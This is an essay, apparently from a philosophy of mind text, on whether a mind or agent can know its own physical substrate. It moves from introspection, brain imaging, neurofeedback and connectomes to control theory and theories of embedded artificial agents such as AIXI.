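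But information can leave a system and come back in. Ruth's scan leaves her head as a magnetic signal, appears on a screen and returns through her eyes. Surgeons sometimes play the firing of neurons through a loudspeaker to help them place an electrode. If the electrode were in a patient's auditory cortex, she could hear her own cells, although the sound would make them fire again. She would always be slightly behind their activity, as Popper's machine was behind its own, and so would the user of an autocerebroscope, an imaginary device that shows people their own brain activity. Researchers also disagree about what Markov blankets are. Dewhurst, Baltieri and their co-authors, replying to 35 commentaries on their work, criticise the indiscriminate use of these blankets and ask what sort of explanation they can provide.

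The word "itself" is also ambiguous. De Léon (1995), in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*, observes that in the study of the mind, the investigator and the object are always of the same kind and sometimes the same thing. Neuroscientists mostly study other people's brains, and a limit on studying their own would not prevent that. If they find that people recall names with the help of the left temporal lobe, Ruth can conclude that she probably does too. She needs measurements of her own brain only to find out how it differs from other people's or what it is doing at the moment.

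The paper drew several comments in the same journal. In *Brain paradox* (2025), Northoff responded that timescales matter. In an earlier article, *The Self and Its Time* (2022), Northoff and Horvat had looked for similarities between how a person's basic sense of self extends through time and the timing of the brain's spontaneous activity. They hoped to narrow the gap between the two kinds of concept a little and did not claim to close it. Timing is a sensible place to look because experiences and brain recordings both have a duration and an order, but a match in timing would not show that an experience and the brain activity are the same thing.

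The title of another comment, Parr and Manohar's *Constrained confabulation* (2025), recalls an idea that Parr and Pezzulo tested on a simulated agent in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (2021). The agent moves through a T-shaped maze with a reward in the left or right arm and a clue to its location in the third arm. Afterwards it has to explain its first or second move. It treats possible reasons as hypotheses and chooses the one that best fits what it did. For example, it may answer that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored the clue. When the researchers broke the assumptions built into the agent's model, it confabulated. Parr and Pezzulo also suggest that hearing one's own explanation can make it seem more plausible.

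On this account, introspection and perception are less different than Battaglia and colleagues assume, because both infer causes from limited data. A brain recording could help Ruth explain her choice, much as an old receipt might remind her why she went to a shop. But the agent explains its moves only by its goals and what it knew. It has no information about the computer running the simulation, so it is no closer to describing its hardware than the shoppers in the stockings experiment were to describing their brains.

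In their reply, also from 2025, Battaglia, Servajean and Friston discuss timescales, self-representation and the roots of consciousness. In their original paper, they had proposed using magnetic stimulation or drugs to study how the two kinds of evidence interact. If such experiments worked, they would be hard to reconcile with the claim that neither kind can ever support the other.

### Introspecting the brain as a brain

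Paul Churchland thought that people could learn to use the concepts of neuroscience in introspection itself. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), he credits the philosophers Paul Feyerabend and Richard Rorty with first exploring this idea in the 1960s. He begins with examples from perception. A child hears a symphony as one seamless sound, but forty years later, as the orchestra's conductor, the same person hears separate chords under a melody. An expert taster can likewise pick out the sugar, tannin and acid in a wine. Both perceive more because they have learned new concepts and practised using them, not because their ears or tongues have improved.

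Churchland argues that introspection is a learned skill, and that people mostly learn to make the distinctions their language already marks. Someone trained in a completed neuroscience might therefore learn to notice the level of dopamine in part of her brain, or how fast the cells in some pathway were firing, as directly as a musician hears a particular chord. He thinks this would feel exactly like ordinary introspection, since the states would be the same.

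The claim that introspection and neuroscience can describe the same thing assumes that mental states are brain states. Paul Churchland defends this assumption by comparing it with an identity that physicists already accept. They say that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules, because the theory of molecular motion reproduces nearly everything that the older theory of heat got right. If neuroscience could do the same for everyday psychology, our ordinary way of talking about thoughts and feelings, he argues that scientists would have the same grounds for identifying mental states with brain states. He regards whether it can as an open empirical question, and has argued elsewhere that everyday psychology may be too mistaken for neuroscience to reproduce in this way.

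The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that people can know their mental states, but not their brain states, by introspection, so the two must be different. Churchland replies that the same reasoning would prove that temperature is not molecular energy, because people can feel temperature but not molecular energy. In fact, their skin responds to molecular energy whether they know it or not. Someone who can tell by feel that a room is at about 20°C can learn to say that its air molecules have an average energy of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

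Churchland discusses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. It seems that she will still learn something when she first sees a ripe tomato. One of his replies is that Mary would gain a new way of knowing a brain state she already knew from books. He adds that if the story refuted materialism, it would equally refute the view that minds consist of a non-physical substance, since Mary could know all about that substance too and still never have seen red.

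Churchland's other reply is that Mary might not be surprised. Skilled musicians told the name of an unusual chord can imagine how it sounds, and then pick it out from three or four they hear. He thinks that if the sensation of red were a certain network of cells firing 90 times a second, Mary could learn to imagine this state in advance and recognise it when it occurred.

### Relabelling and perceiving

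The temperature example shows what is wrong with the proposal as it stands, because a person who reports joules instead of degrees has only learned a new unit. The feeling of warmth doesn't indicate that molecules exist, and she would report joules just as confidently if the theory behind her report were false. People who believed that heat was a fluid could have learned to report its pressure in the same way. Ruth could learn to say "my dopamine is low" whenever she felt flat, but this wouldn't acquaint her with dopamine, just as it doesn't acquaint the people who say it now.

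In *Churchland on Reduction, Qualia, and Introspection*, Sydney Shoemaker granted that people might learn to report dopamine levels and firing rates in what he called a "quasi-introspective" way. He questioned whether this possibility strengthens the case for reducing minds to brains. It does not seem to, because people could also learn to make such reports if experiences merely accompanied brain states reliably.

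Mandik (2006) describes a more radical objection than Metzinger's claim that most of the self-model is transparent. According to this objection, someone who sees a blue square on a wall and tries to introspect her experience finds only blueness and squareness, which the experience attributes to the wall. If introspection never reveals any feature of the experience itself, it gives the concepts of neuroscience nothing to apply to. But this goes too far, because if she takes off her glasses and the square looks blurred, she can tell that her vision has changed and the wall has not.

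*Introspecting brain* rejects the comparison with perception, arguing that people don't perceive even outside objects directly, so it makes no sense to extend direct perception to the brain. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because Churchland needs only reports that people make without consciously working them out. Musicians can name chords this way, however much processing goes on between the ear and the answer.

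The musical example is better than the one about temperature because musicians learn more than labels. If someone tells a trained musician that a three-note chord has four notes, she can listen for the fourth and discover that it isn't there. She can do this because different places along the inner ear respond to different frequencies, which separates the notes. Her brain received this information even before she was trained, and training taught her to use it.

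This suggests that a person might learn to introspect the firing rate of a pathway, because cells further along respond differently to fast and slow firing. A person is unlikely to learn to introspect the chemistry of a synapse. Jæger and Tveito's two models differed widely in glutamate concentration but hardly at all in the peak current into the next cell. If two real synapses differed in the same way, the difference would have almost no effect on the rest of the brain, and no amount of training could teach Ruth to detect it.

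Colour is a harder case. Churchland cites a theory by the inventor Edwin Land, in which three values specify every colour that people can see, and suggests that sensations of colour may be like three-note chords. People do notice some structure in colours, since orange looks both reddish and yellowish. But yellow looks simple, even though yellow light strongly excites two of the eye's three types of cone. It still looks simple to vision scientists, who have known this for generations. This is not decisive, because they have not had the systematic training that Churchland imagines. Churchland (2014), in *Consciousness and the introspection of "qualitative simples"*, notes that some people may insist that only the qualities of experience are truly simple, because the qualities of outside objects have all turned out to be analysable.

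A fair test would begin with two brain states that feel the same to untrained people but look different in recordings. Trainees would practise with feedback, as Kamiya's participants did, and then sort new examples without it. If they succeeded, they would have learned to tell the states apart, but they might be relying on a side effect such as tension in the shoulders. Researchers could check for this by varying the tension and the brain activity separately.

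Researchers could teach half the trainees a false theory, for example one that swaps fast firing with slow or gives a state too many parts. If both groups made their introspective reports with equal ease and nobody noticed a problem, the training would have taught them only labels. If the misled trainees complained that the theory didn't fit their experience, they would be perceiving some of the structure of their own brain activity.

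Churchland proposes a test in which Mary has to identify the 90-hertz state as the kind a tomato would cause, and then do the same for other new states. The experimenters would have to show her plain patches of colour, because she could recognise a tomato by its shape. If she had to match six new colours, shown in random order, to six descriptions, her chance of getting them all right by guessing would be one in 720. She might still work out the answers from what she knew about which colours resemble each other. Even so, her success would show that physical concepts can reveal more about experience than Jackson's story suggests.

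### Concepts, evidence or acquaintance

Suppose Ruth goes through years of this training and passes every test. McGinn could accept the result without changing his mind. He never denied that people can learn which brain states go with which experiences. In his view, they lack a concept they would need to understand the connection, and Ruth's training would not have given her one. This makes his position hard to refute, but it also means the knowledge he thinks people can never have is narrower than it first appears.

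Battaglia and colleagues think the barrier is one of evidence, so on their view the result would matter much more. Ruth's introspective reports would predict what a machine was about to record, and the recordings would confirm her reports. She could reasonably use each to check the other.

Churchland would say that Ruth had been acquainted with her brain states all along and had lacked only the skill to recognise them as brain states. If she failed every test despite good training, that would be strong evidence against his proposal, at least for the brain states she had tried to recognise. It would not count against Papineau's proposal, because one event can have two descriptions even if nobody ever learns to apply both by introspection.

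## Whether the knowledge has to be inside the knower

If Ruth can't introspect her neurons, she might still learn about them from a screen, a book or another person. Whether this would count as a mind knowing itself depends partly on what "internal" means. Knowledge could count as internal because she gets it by introspection, because her body stores it, or because her brain uses it to run itself.

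### A live display of one's own brain

The philosopher Herbert Feigl came up with the idea of the **autocerebroscope**, a device that would combine introspection with outside observation. *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (Feigl, 1967), an essay first published in 1958, describes a person attending to his growing anger, or to a tune, while a screen shows a greatly magnified picture of the electrical currents in his brain. Feigl compared the device to the fluoroscope, an X-ray machine that lets people watch their own hearts beat. He expected something on the screen to swell as the tune got louder.

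Feigl, like Papineau after him, identified experiences with brain events. He thought these matching patterns would be the most direct evidence anyone could have for that identity, but he admitted that they could not prove it. He preferred identity to mere correlation partly because it is simpler.

Even if the device worked instantly, signals from Ruth's eyes would take roughly a tenth of a second to affect what she saw. This delay would hardly matter for anger that builds over a minute, but a nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, so it would be over before she saw it. She would have to compare the picture with her memory of the moment before, and memory is unreliable over such short intervals.

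Watching the screen would also change the activity on display. If the screen showed Ruth's visual cortex, the picture and the activity would keep altering each other, as when someone points a video camera at its own monitor. The loop might settle down, or the delay might make it swing back and forth. Feigl's tune partly avoids the problem, because Ruth would be looking at activity that mostly has to do with hearing. Anger is harder, because studying the screen would probably calm her. In all these cases, the display would still show her brain activity accurately, including the effects of watching, but with a slight delay.

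Suppose Daniel watches the same screen. He sees the same patterns, but only Ruth hears the tune in her head, so he has to ask her which patterns go with what she hears. Feigl argued that this sort of advantage helps people make discoveries but isn't needed to justify them. Ruth can guess the matches faster, and anyone can then test her guesses. Feigl imagined a Martian without emotions who could predict everything people would do at a solemn commemoration. The Martian couldn't label their feelings from its own experience, but Feigl thought it could know about them by inference.

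Ruth has one other advantage. Given two unlabelled screens, one showing her brain and one showing a stranger's, she could identify hers by starting and stopping the tune in her head and seeing which picture changed. Daniel could do this only if she told him when she started and stopped. She therefore has privileged access to the timing of the tune, but what she learns about neurons comes from the screen, and Daniel can learn it too.

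The psychologist Paul Meehl developed the thought experiment in a 1966 essay, *The Compleat Autocerebroscopist*, and considered what to think if the viewer's report conflicted with the display. Suppose Ruth says that she is seeing red while the screen shows the pattern that has always gone with green. If the screen also showed a fault in the part of her brain that puts experiences into words, she would have a good reason to doubt what she had just said, even though it was about her own experience. The display could then correct her introspective reports as well as add to them.

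Like the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, Meehl also objected to Feigl's view on the grounds that a patch of green looks smooth and uniform, whereas brain activity consists of many separate cells firing. Feigl had suggested that both could be true of one event, because one area of the brain might scan another and pick up only its gross features, much as a fast-spinning disc with black and white sectors looks grey. He offered this only as a conceivable model, not as neurophysiology. If the model is right, the green looks smooth because the scanning area misses detail, which a detailed display would restore.

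### Brain-imaging feedback

The nearest real device to Feigl's is the brain scanner used for feedback, which shows people much less. In *Modulating the sense of agency in functional neurological disorder*, patients played a game for 60 seconds while trying to raise the activity of one region on the right side of the brain. For five seconds they then saw a bar whose height showed the average change in the region's activity over that minute, and they rested for 25 seconds before starting again. The explicit display therefore gave each patient one number about one region every 90 seconds.

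Christopher deCharms and colleagues made the method well known in 2005, when they tried to teach people in a single session to control the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain. According to *Neurofeedback for Pain Management*, the researchers compared eight healthy people who saw real feedback from this region with four control groups, three of eight people and one of four. They also trained eight patients with chronic pain and compared them with four who got feedback about bodily signals instead of brain activity.

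The healthy people learned to raise and lower the activity, and the pain they felt from heat on the skin changed with it. *fMRI Brain-Computer Interface* reports that this did not happen in people who trained without the scanner's feedback, saw feedback from another region, or saw a recording of someone else's brain. The patients reported less of their usual pain. The controls were good for such an early study, but the groups were so small that a few unusual people could have changed the results a lot.

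The control condition, in which people are shown a recording of someone else's brain activity, is a real-life version of the two-screen test. It works only if they don't notice that the activity isn't their own. A thermometer bar that lags several seconds behind the brain makes the substitution easier to miss, but it is very different from Feigl's screen.

Later trials have had mixed results. In *Self-Regulation of Brain Activity in Patients with Postherpetic Neuralgia* (2015), six of the eight patients in the experimental group learned to control the same region. But in *Cortical networks underlying successful control of nociceptive processing using real-time fMRI* (2022), people who managed to change the activity of pain-related regions rated their pain no differently. This is evidence against the idea that pain is just the activity of those regions, but not against the idea that it is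 activity spread over a larger network.

The study closest to the question of self-knowledge is *Real-time fMRI neurofeedback boosts heartbeat perception by modulating insula activation pattern* (2025). For about 40 minutes, 28 people received real feedback from the right insula, a region involved in sensing the body, and 26 received sham feedback. The real-feedback group became better at perceiving their heartbeats, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they controlled the insula. Within the real-feedback group, people who learned more control improved more at perceiving their heartbeats. A brain display may therefore have improved people's perception of their hearts, but this isn't evidence that it let them perceive their insulas.

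A feedback bar can also affect people through what they believe about it. Klöbl, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective regulation success mediates the influence of neurofeedback performance on mood*, trained 25 healthy people over six sessions to lower activity in two regions involved in emotion, with raising it as the control condition. They found no training effects. Performance still influenced people's mood, but through how successful they felt.

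People can form such beliefs without any display. According to Discover, a 2019 study by MacDuffie and colleagues asked people to rate the activity of their own amygdala, a region often linked to fear. The ratings had no relation to what the scanner recorded, but people who reported more anxiety and stress gave higher ratings. They seem to have used a theory to infer their brain activity from their feelings. The Discover writer was less impressed after reading the text of a video used in the study, so it is unclear how much of the theory people already held.

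Moving a bar on request is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because someone can find that thinking about a beach makes the bar fall without knowing what it measures. Kamiya's experiments on the alpha rhythm were more informative, because he asked people to say what their brains were doing before he told them.

### Notebooks and laboratories

In their 1998 article *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that part of a person's mind can lie outside the body. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, whereas a woman called Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers say that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

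Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as something the person already believes. Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it easily, and automatically trusts what it says. He also wrote the information down because he had once accepted it, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure this was necessary. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that being connected to a mental process does not make something part of it. They think Otto's notebook helps him remember but is not part of his memory.

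Suppose Ruth's phone held a complete record of her brain from last Tuesday. The record would fail most of Clark and Chalmers's tests, because she could not navigate it and would have no everyday use for it. If she did come to rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook, her mind would include the phone, so a complete account of what her mind runs on would also have to cover the phone's circuits and memory. The phone could hold a complete record of her brain, but not of both her brain and itself, for the reason Breuer gave.

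Whether the notebook is part of Otto matters only for knowing a complete description, and nobody needs to settle it to know the working principles. Ruth can know that glutamate carries signals between neurons because she read it in a reliable textbook, even if she has to look up the word "glutamate".

Most of what people know about brains depends on other people in this way. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. He concluded that either the group knows the result even though no member does, or each member can know it by trusting the others. Neuroscience is similar, since the person who builds the microscope may know little about the chemistry of synapses. On either view, no single person has all the evidence. If self-knowledge had to rest on evidence inside the knower's own head, it would exclude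 nearly everything anyone has learned about neurons.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Wiring maps of neural tissue, called connectomes, show that this kind of knowledge is far too detailed to fit in anyone's head. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each cell from slice to slice.

| Tissue | Year | Cells | Synapses |
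|---|---|---|---|
| Whole nervous system of a roundworm | 1986 | 302 neurons | several thousand |
| Whole brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | about 139,000 neurons | about 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex | 2024 | about 57,000 | about 150 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex | 2025 | about 200,000 | about 520 million |

In 2025 researchers also released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons. The human sample came from a woman with epilepsy, whose surgeons had to remove healthy tissue to reach the source of her seizures. The images of that sample take up 1.4 petabytes. Ruth's brain is more than a million times larger than the sample, so images of all of it at the same resolution would fill over a billion one-terabyte drives.

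These maps leave out a lot. The roundworm's map has existed for forty years, and researchers still can't use it to predict everything the worm will do. In a 2023 study, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. A map of Ruth's temporal lobe might show which cells connect to which, but not what they were doing when she thought of Daniel.

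Maturana predicted a difficulty of this kind in *Biology of Cognition* (1970). He wrote that a list of how every nerve cell responds to its inputs would not give us a system that can think and describe itself. He thought an explanation would require building, in theory or in practice, a system that does what the nervous system does. Recent work partly supports his view. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The network predicted the responses of many of the real neurons. The wiring map alone was not enough, because the researchers also had to assume what the circuit was for, but the map made these predictions about particular cells possible.

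### What a regulator has to contain

The other sense of "internal" concerns use. A brain keeps itself running, and two results in control theory seem to imply that it needs a model of itself to do so. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby titled their 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title is right and Ruth's brain regulates itself well, that brain must be a model of itself, perhaps down to the ions.

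The **good regulator theorem** proves less than this. In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state *S*, the regulator takes an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. A good regulator makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by entropy, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem states that among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest are those whose action is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

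To see why, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. Always producing whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so the best regulators produce only one outcome in each state. If two actions lead to that outcome, choosing between them at random is needlessly complicated, so the simplest regulator always takes the same one.

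A small example shows how little such a "model" may contain:

| State of the system | Outcome of action A | Outcome of action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | steady | drifting |
| 2 | steady | drifting |
| 3 | drifting | steady |

A regulator that takes action A in states 1 and 2 and action B in state 3 keeps the system steady. It doesn't distinguish state 1 from state 2, because A works in both. If A worked in all three states, a regulator that always did A would also satisfy the theorem, with no information about the system. Since entropy measures only variation, a regulator that did the opposite in every state, and so kept the system drifting, would count as equally good.

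In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a stronger version. His regulator receives evidence about the system and must store a summary of it before receiving one of many possible goals. If those goals are varied enough, the best summary must preserve everything the evidence reveals about how probable each state of the system is. Such a summary is much more like a model, but it needs to keep only the distinctions that matter to some goal the regulator might have. None of Ruth's goals depends on where a particular sodium ion is, so even this version doesn't require her brain to keep track of one.

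Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci re-examined the theorem in 2025. They proved that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs may be trivial, so the result also covers simple machines that succeed without any apparent model. They also say that the observer attributes the model to the agent, and that it is a model of the environment even when the agent is regulating its own internal state. An argument that self-regulation requires a model of the substrate would need nearly the opposite result.

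The other result, the **internal model principle**, is more demanding. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in 1976 for linear systems. It applies to a controller that must bring an error to zero despite outside signals of a certain type, even if the properties of the system change slightly. Such a controller has to use feedback from the error, and its feedback loop has to contain, for each quantity it regulates, a copy of the dynamics that generate the outside signals.

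The simplest case is a constant disturbance. Let *x* be the error, *u* the controller's action and *d* a constant push from outside, with d*x*/d*t* = −*ax* + *u* + *d*, where *a* is positive. If the controller pushes back in proportion to the error, *u* = −*kx*, the error settles at *d*/(*a* + *k*), which is zero only if *d* is. Suppose the controller instead adds up the error over time in a store *q*, so that d*q*/d*t* = *x*, and acts by *u* = −*kq*. The system can now settle only when *x* is zero, and *q* is then *d*/*k*. The store is the copy that the principle requires, because without any error it stays constant, as the disturbance does.

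The copy describes the disturbance but not the machinery. Cruise control can use such a store to hold a car's speed on a steady hill, and the same store would work in a boat against a steady current. In 2000 Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that the bacterium *E. coli* also uses this kind of control to adjust its response to a constant level of a chemical. Its store consists of chemical changes to certain proteins, so the bacterium has an internal model that doesn't describe the chemistry it is made of. In another 2025 paper, Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo generalised the principle and showed that the controller's state can be read as a belief about which states the environment, the source of the disturbance, might be in.

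A system that regulates its own substrate may have to track some of it. Neurons strengthen or weaken their synapses to keep their average firing rate within a certain range, and they appear to use calcium levels inside the cell to detect how much they have been firing. But this signal covers only the firing rate being controlled, and Ruth has no access to it. So neither theorem implies that a self-regulating brain must represent its whole substrate, or that what it does represent must become knowledge the person can use.

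### Maturana and the observer

Maturana, a Chilean biologist, would have gone further and denied that living systems need to represent their own workings. He described a living thing as a circular process that keeps producing the parts it needs to continue. Cells break down food for energy, use the energy to build proteins, and use some of those proteins to break down more food. These chemical reactions don't require any part of the cell to describe them.

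He thought the same of nervous systems. A nerve cell responds only to the activity of other cells, and nothing in that activity marks whether it began inside or outside the body. Maturana compared behaviour to flying by instruments, in which the plane's engines and flaps respond to keep the readings where they should be. Someone on the ground may see the plane clear a mountain, but keeping the readings right doesn't require a picture of a mountain. Similarly, an observer may say that Ruth's brain contains information about sodium, when inside it there is only activity leading to other activity.

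As evidence, Maturana cited a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark, except for periods in the light when one kitten could walk and its movements carried another around. The passive kitten did not learn to guide itself by sight. Maturana concluded that a cat learns links between its movements and its sensations, not how to handle an environment. But the result fits equally well with the idea that kittens build a representation of their surroundings and have to move around to do so.

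Later research makes Maturana's strongest claim hard to accept. Some cells in a rodent's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues artificially activated such cells in mice that had learned to lick for a reward at a certain spot, and the mice behaved as if they were there. A defender of Maturana could say that only the experimenter connects the cells with the place, but the rest of the brain evidently uses their activity as a sign of location. In that sense, the activity represents location whether or not anyone is observing it.

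Maturana's account of self-description is more plausible. He wrote that "anything said is said by an observer", and that people become observers through language. He treated language as behaviour by which one organism directs another to something within the other's own experience. It therefore needs at least two organisms that are similar enough to direct each other this way. Once a person can also direct herself this way, she can describe herself, then describe herself describing, and so on. He inferred that self-consciousness lies entirely in language and is not a neurophysiological phenomenon.

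This fits how Ruth learned about glutamate, which other people had named, studied and explained to her, but it is a poor fit for much of her other self-knowledge. She can feel thirsty, or feel that she is about to remember a name, without describing it to anyone, and chimpanzees can use a mirror to find a mark on their own faces. Maturana did accept that thinking doesn't need language. He defined thinking as the nervous system interacting with some of its own states, and cited people whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated, in whom the half that can't speak can still reason. Language is not essential under the definition of a reflective system that requires only the use of such states, though detailed theories of synapses are probably impossible without it.

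The obvious objection is that the observer is a living system too, so whatever is true of the organism is also true of the biologist studying it, including Maturana as he wrote about nerve cells. He acknowledged this on the first page of his argument. He replied that "the observer explains the observer", that nobody can get outside language by talking, and that nothing more can be said about whatever lies beneath it. He defended the theory by its consistency as a whole. But a consistent theory can be false, so its consistency doesn't give anyone who starts from different assumptions a reason to accept it.

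He also held that only a full reproduction of a thing fully explains it, which is a very strict standard. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands without building another one, and a perfect copy of Ruth's brain would be just as puzzling as the original.

If Maturana's statements about nerve cells are only about how observers talk, they can't show that Ruth's brain lacks representations of its own chemistry. But if they are true of nerve cells in the ordinary sense, then a living system has correctly described the machinery of living systems. Maturana helped record the signals that a frog's eye sends to its brain, and he wrote that instruments expand what people can know. He learned how neurons work from electrodes, microscopes and other scientists, then applied that knowledge to himself.

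## How artificial agents model their own bodies and hardware

Engineers can inspect an artificial agent's parts and compare them with whatever the agent represents about itself, which nobody can yet do with Ruth. But the best-known mathematical theory of an ideal agent leaves out the agent's machinery. More recent theories treat the agent as part of its world, and engineers have built robots that learn the shape of their bodies and networks that predict their own activity.

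### An ideal agent outside its world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theory of an artificial agent, in 2000. On each turn, the agent sends out an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI starts with a list of every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each one a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. After each percept, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the list.

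AIXI predicts its percepts but not its actions, because its actions are inputs to every environment it considers. If AIXI controlled a robot arm, it could learn how the arm responds to commands, since the arm is part of the environment. It could also learn from a camera that there is a computer in the corner, and that hitting the computer changes the camera's image. But it could not represent that this computer chooses its actions.

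AIXI also differs in kind from the environments it considers, because a computer can generate each of them but no computer could run AIXI itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from their world and interact with it only through fixed channels. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains the wrong kind of agent. They don't object that it is impractical, since a theory can be useful even if nobody could run it.

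### An agent that is part of its world

Demski and Garrabrant compare two imaginary players. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees on a screen and controls with buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy, whose game is real life, is an **embedded agent**, meaning she is smaller than her world, made of the same kind of parts, and able to reason about those parts and change them.

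An exact model of Emmy's world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, and Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". For the reason Breuer gave, this is true of Emmy's complete state, but not of every description of her. Demski and Garrabrant discuss programs that contain their own code, using the same trick as a program that prints itself. They also allow that an agent might know the true laws of physics and how the world began, but only be able to work out the consequences roughly. Emmy lacks room for the detail, so she has to rely on high-level models, which describe tables and chairs rather than atoms. Nobody has a good general account of how an agent should move between such models and more detailed ones, or what it should do when they conflict.

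Self-knowledge can also interfere with choosing. Suppose a program choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill has deduced from its own code that it will take the ten. If it compares the options by calculating the probability of each outcome given each action, it must divide by the probability of that action. The probability that it takes the five is zero, so the calculation for that option is undefined.

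One suggested fix is for the program to stay somewhat uncertain about itself, since it could know its code perfectly but not its hardware. Demski and Garrabrant reply with the example of an agent that nearly always takes the left of two paths. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably malfunction in other ways too. So it expects going right to turn out badly and keeps going left, even if the right-hand path is better. Its belief about its circuits may be true, but it is a mistake to use that belief to predict what would happen if it chose to go right.

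### From colours to tiles

An embedded agent also has to connect its model of the physical world to the data it receives. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) illustrates this with an imaginary agent, Cai, whose only data are groups of four colours. Cai's model depicts the world as a grid of nine tiles, each white, black or grey, with Cai as the black tile in the middle. Each colour comes from one of the four tiles next to Cai. When Bensinger says that Cai has beliefs and experiences, he means only that it processes information in certain ways, not that it is conscious.

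Cai has received four groups so far. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that explain them, and they disagree about the tile to the north:

| Step | South | West | North | East | North tile, hypothesis A | North tile, hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta | white | white |
| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow | white | white |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta | black | grey |
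| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow | white | white |

In hypothesis A, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The north tile must then have turned black at step 3 and white again at step 4, so the laws of this world must include special rules for when tiles turn black or white. In hypothesis B, grey tiles look cyan when they are to the north. The north tile was then grey at step 3, so the only law needed is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades.

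Each hypothesis has a physical part, which describes the tiles and their laws, and a **bridge hypothesis**, which links the tiles to Cai's colours. The physical part alone doesn't predict Cai's data. Suppose Cai works out that the north tile will be grey at the next step. Cai only ever receives cyan, magenta or yellow, so it needs a bridge to work out which colour to expect. A's bridge predicts magenta and B's predicts cyan. Without a bridge, no colour Cai receives can count for or against the physical part. The bridge must also specify which tile is Cai, since an agent in a corner would have different neighbours.

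Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge and hypothesis B has the simpler physics, and Cai doesn't yet have the data to decide between them. Bensinger warns against simplifying either part without regard for the other. With a complicated enough bridge, an agent could explain all its data while believing that the universe is a single apricot. If it insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own sensations.

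Cai's model of itself is too simple, because one tile with three possible shades could not carry out Cai's reasoning. To predict its own behaviour reliably, Cai would need another bridge, between its data and its hardware. Bensinger imagines an AI that can break its visual field down into ones and zeros and examines its own transistors through a microscope. It finds that each has a positive or negative voltage, but must still work out which voltage corresponds to a one. It could test this by changing a digit and watching the transistor, much as Ruth could identify her own brain display by starting and stopping a tune in her head.

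An AI might also learn about its hardware from the inside. If it could sense how much memory it was using, it would know that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. Its designers could instead build in a fixed rule linking its data to its hardware, but Bensinger points out that they can't be certain of the rule, and that it might become false if the hardware changed.

An agent may need a bridge hypothesis even if its data are just physical states. Bensinger allows that such a hypothesis may identify a sensation with a state of the hardware, as Papineau identifies pain with brain activity. Even if such an identity is true, an agent that hasn't accepted it can't use its physics to predict what it will sense.

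### An agent that predicts its own actions

One way to include AIXI in the world it models is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a version of AIXI that does this using a single universal distribution over both. The agent's own behaviour is too complex to be among the possibilities it considers, and they used this to prove that it fails to learn from certain sequences of actions and percepts.

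Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed a theory that avoids this difficulty. Their agent considers a list of possible universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* a possible next action, and *w*(λ | *h*) the weight the agent currently gives to universe λ. The agent predicts its own next action by averaging over the list:

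ρ(*a* | *h*) = Σ *w*(λ | *h*) λ(*a* | *h*)

An artificial agent's self-model can consist of its predictions about its own actions. After acting, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses about its universe that predicted the action, so its own behaviour counts as evidence about the world.

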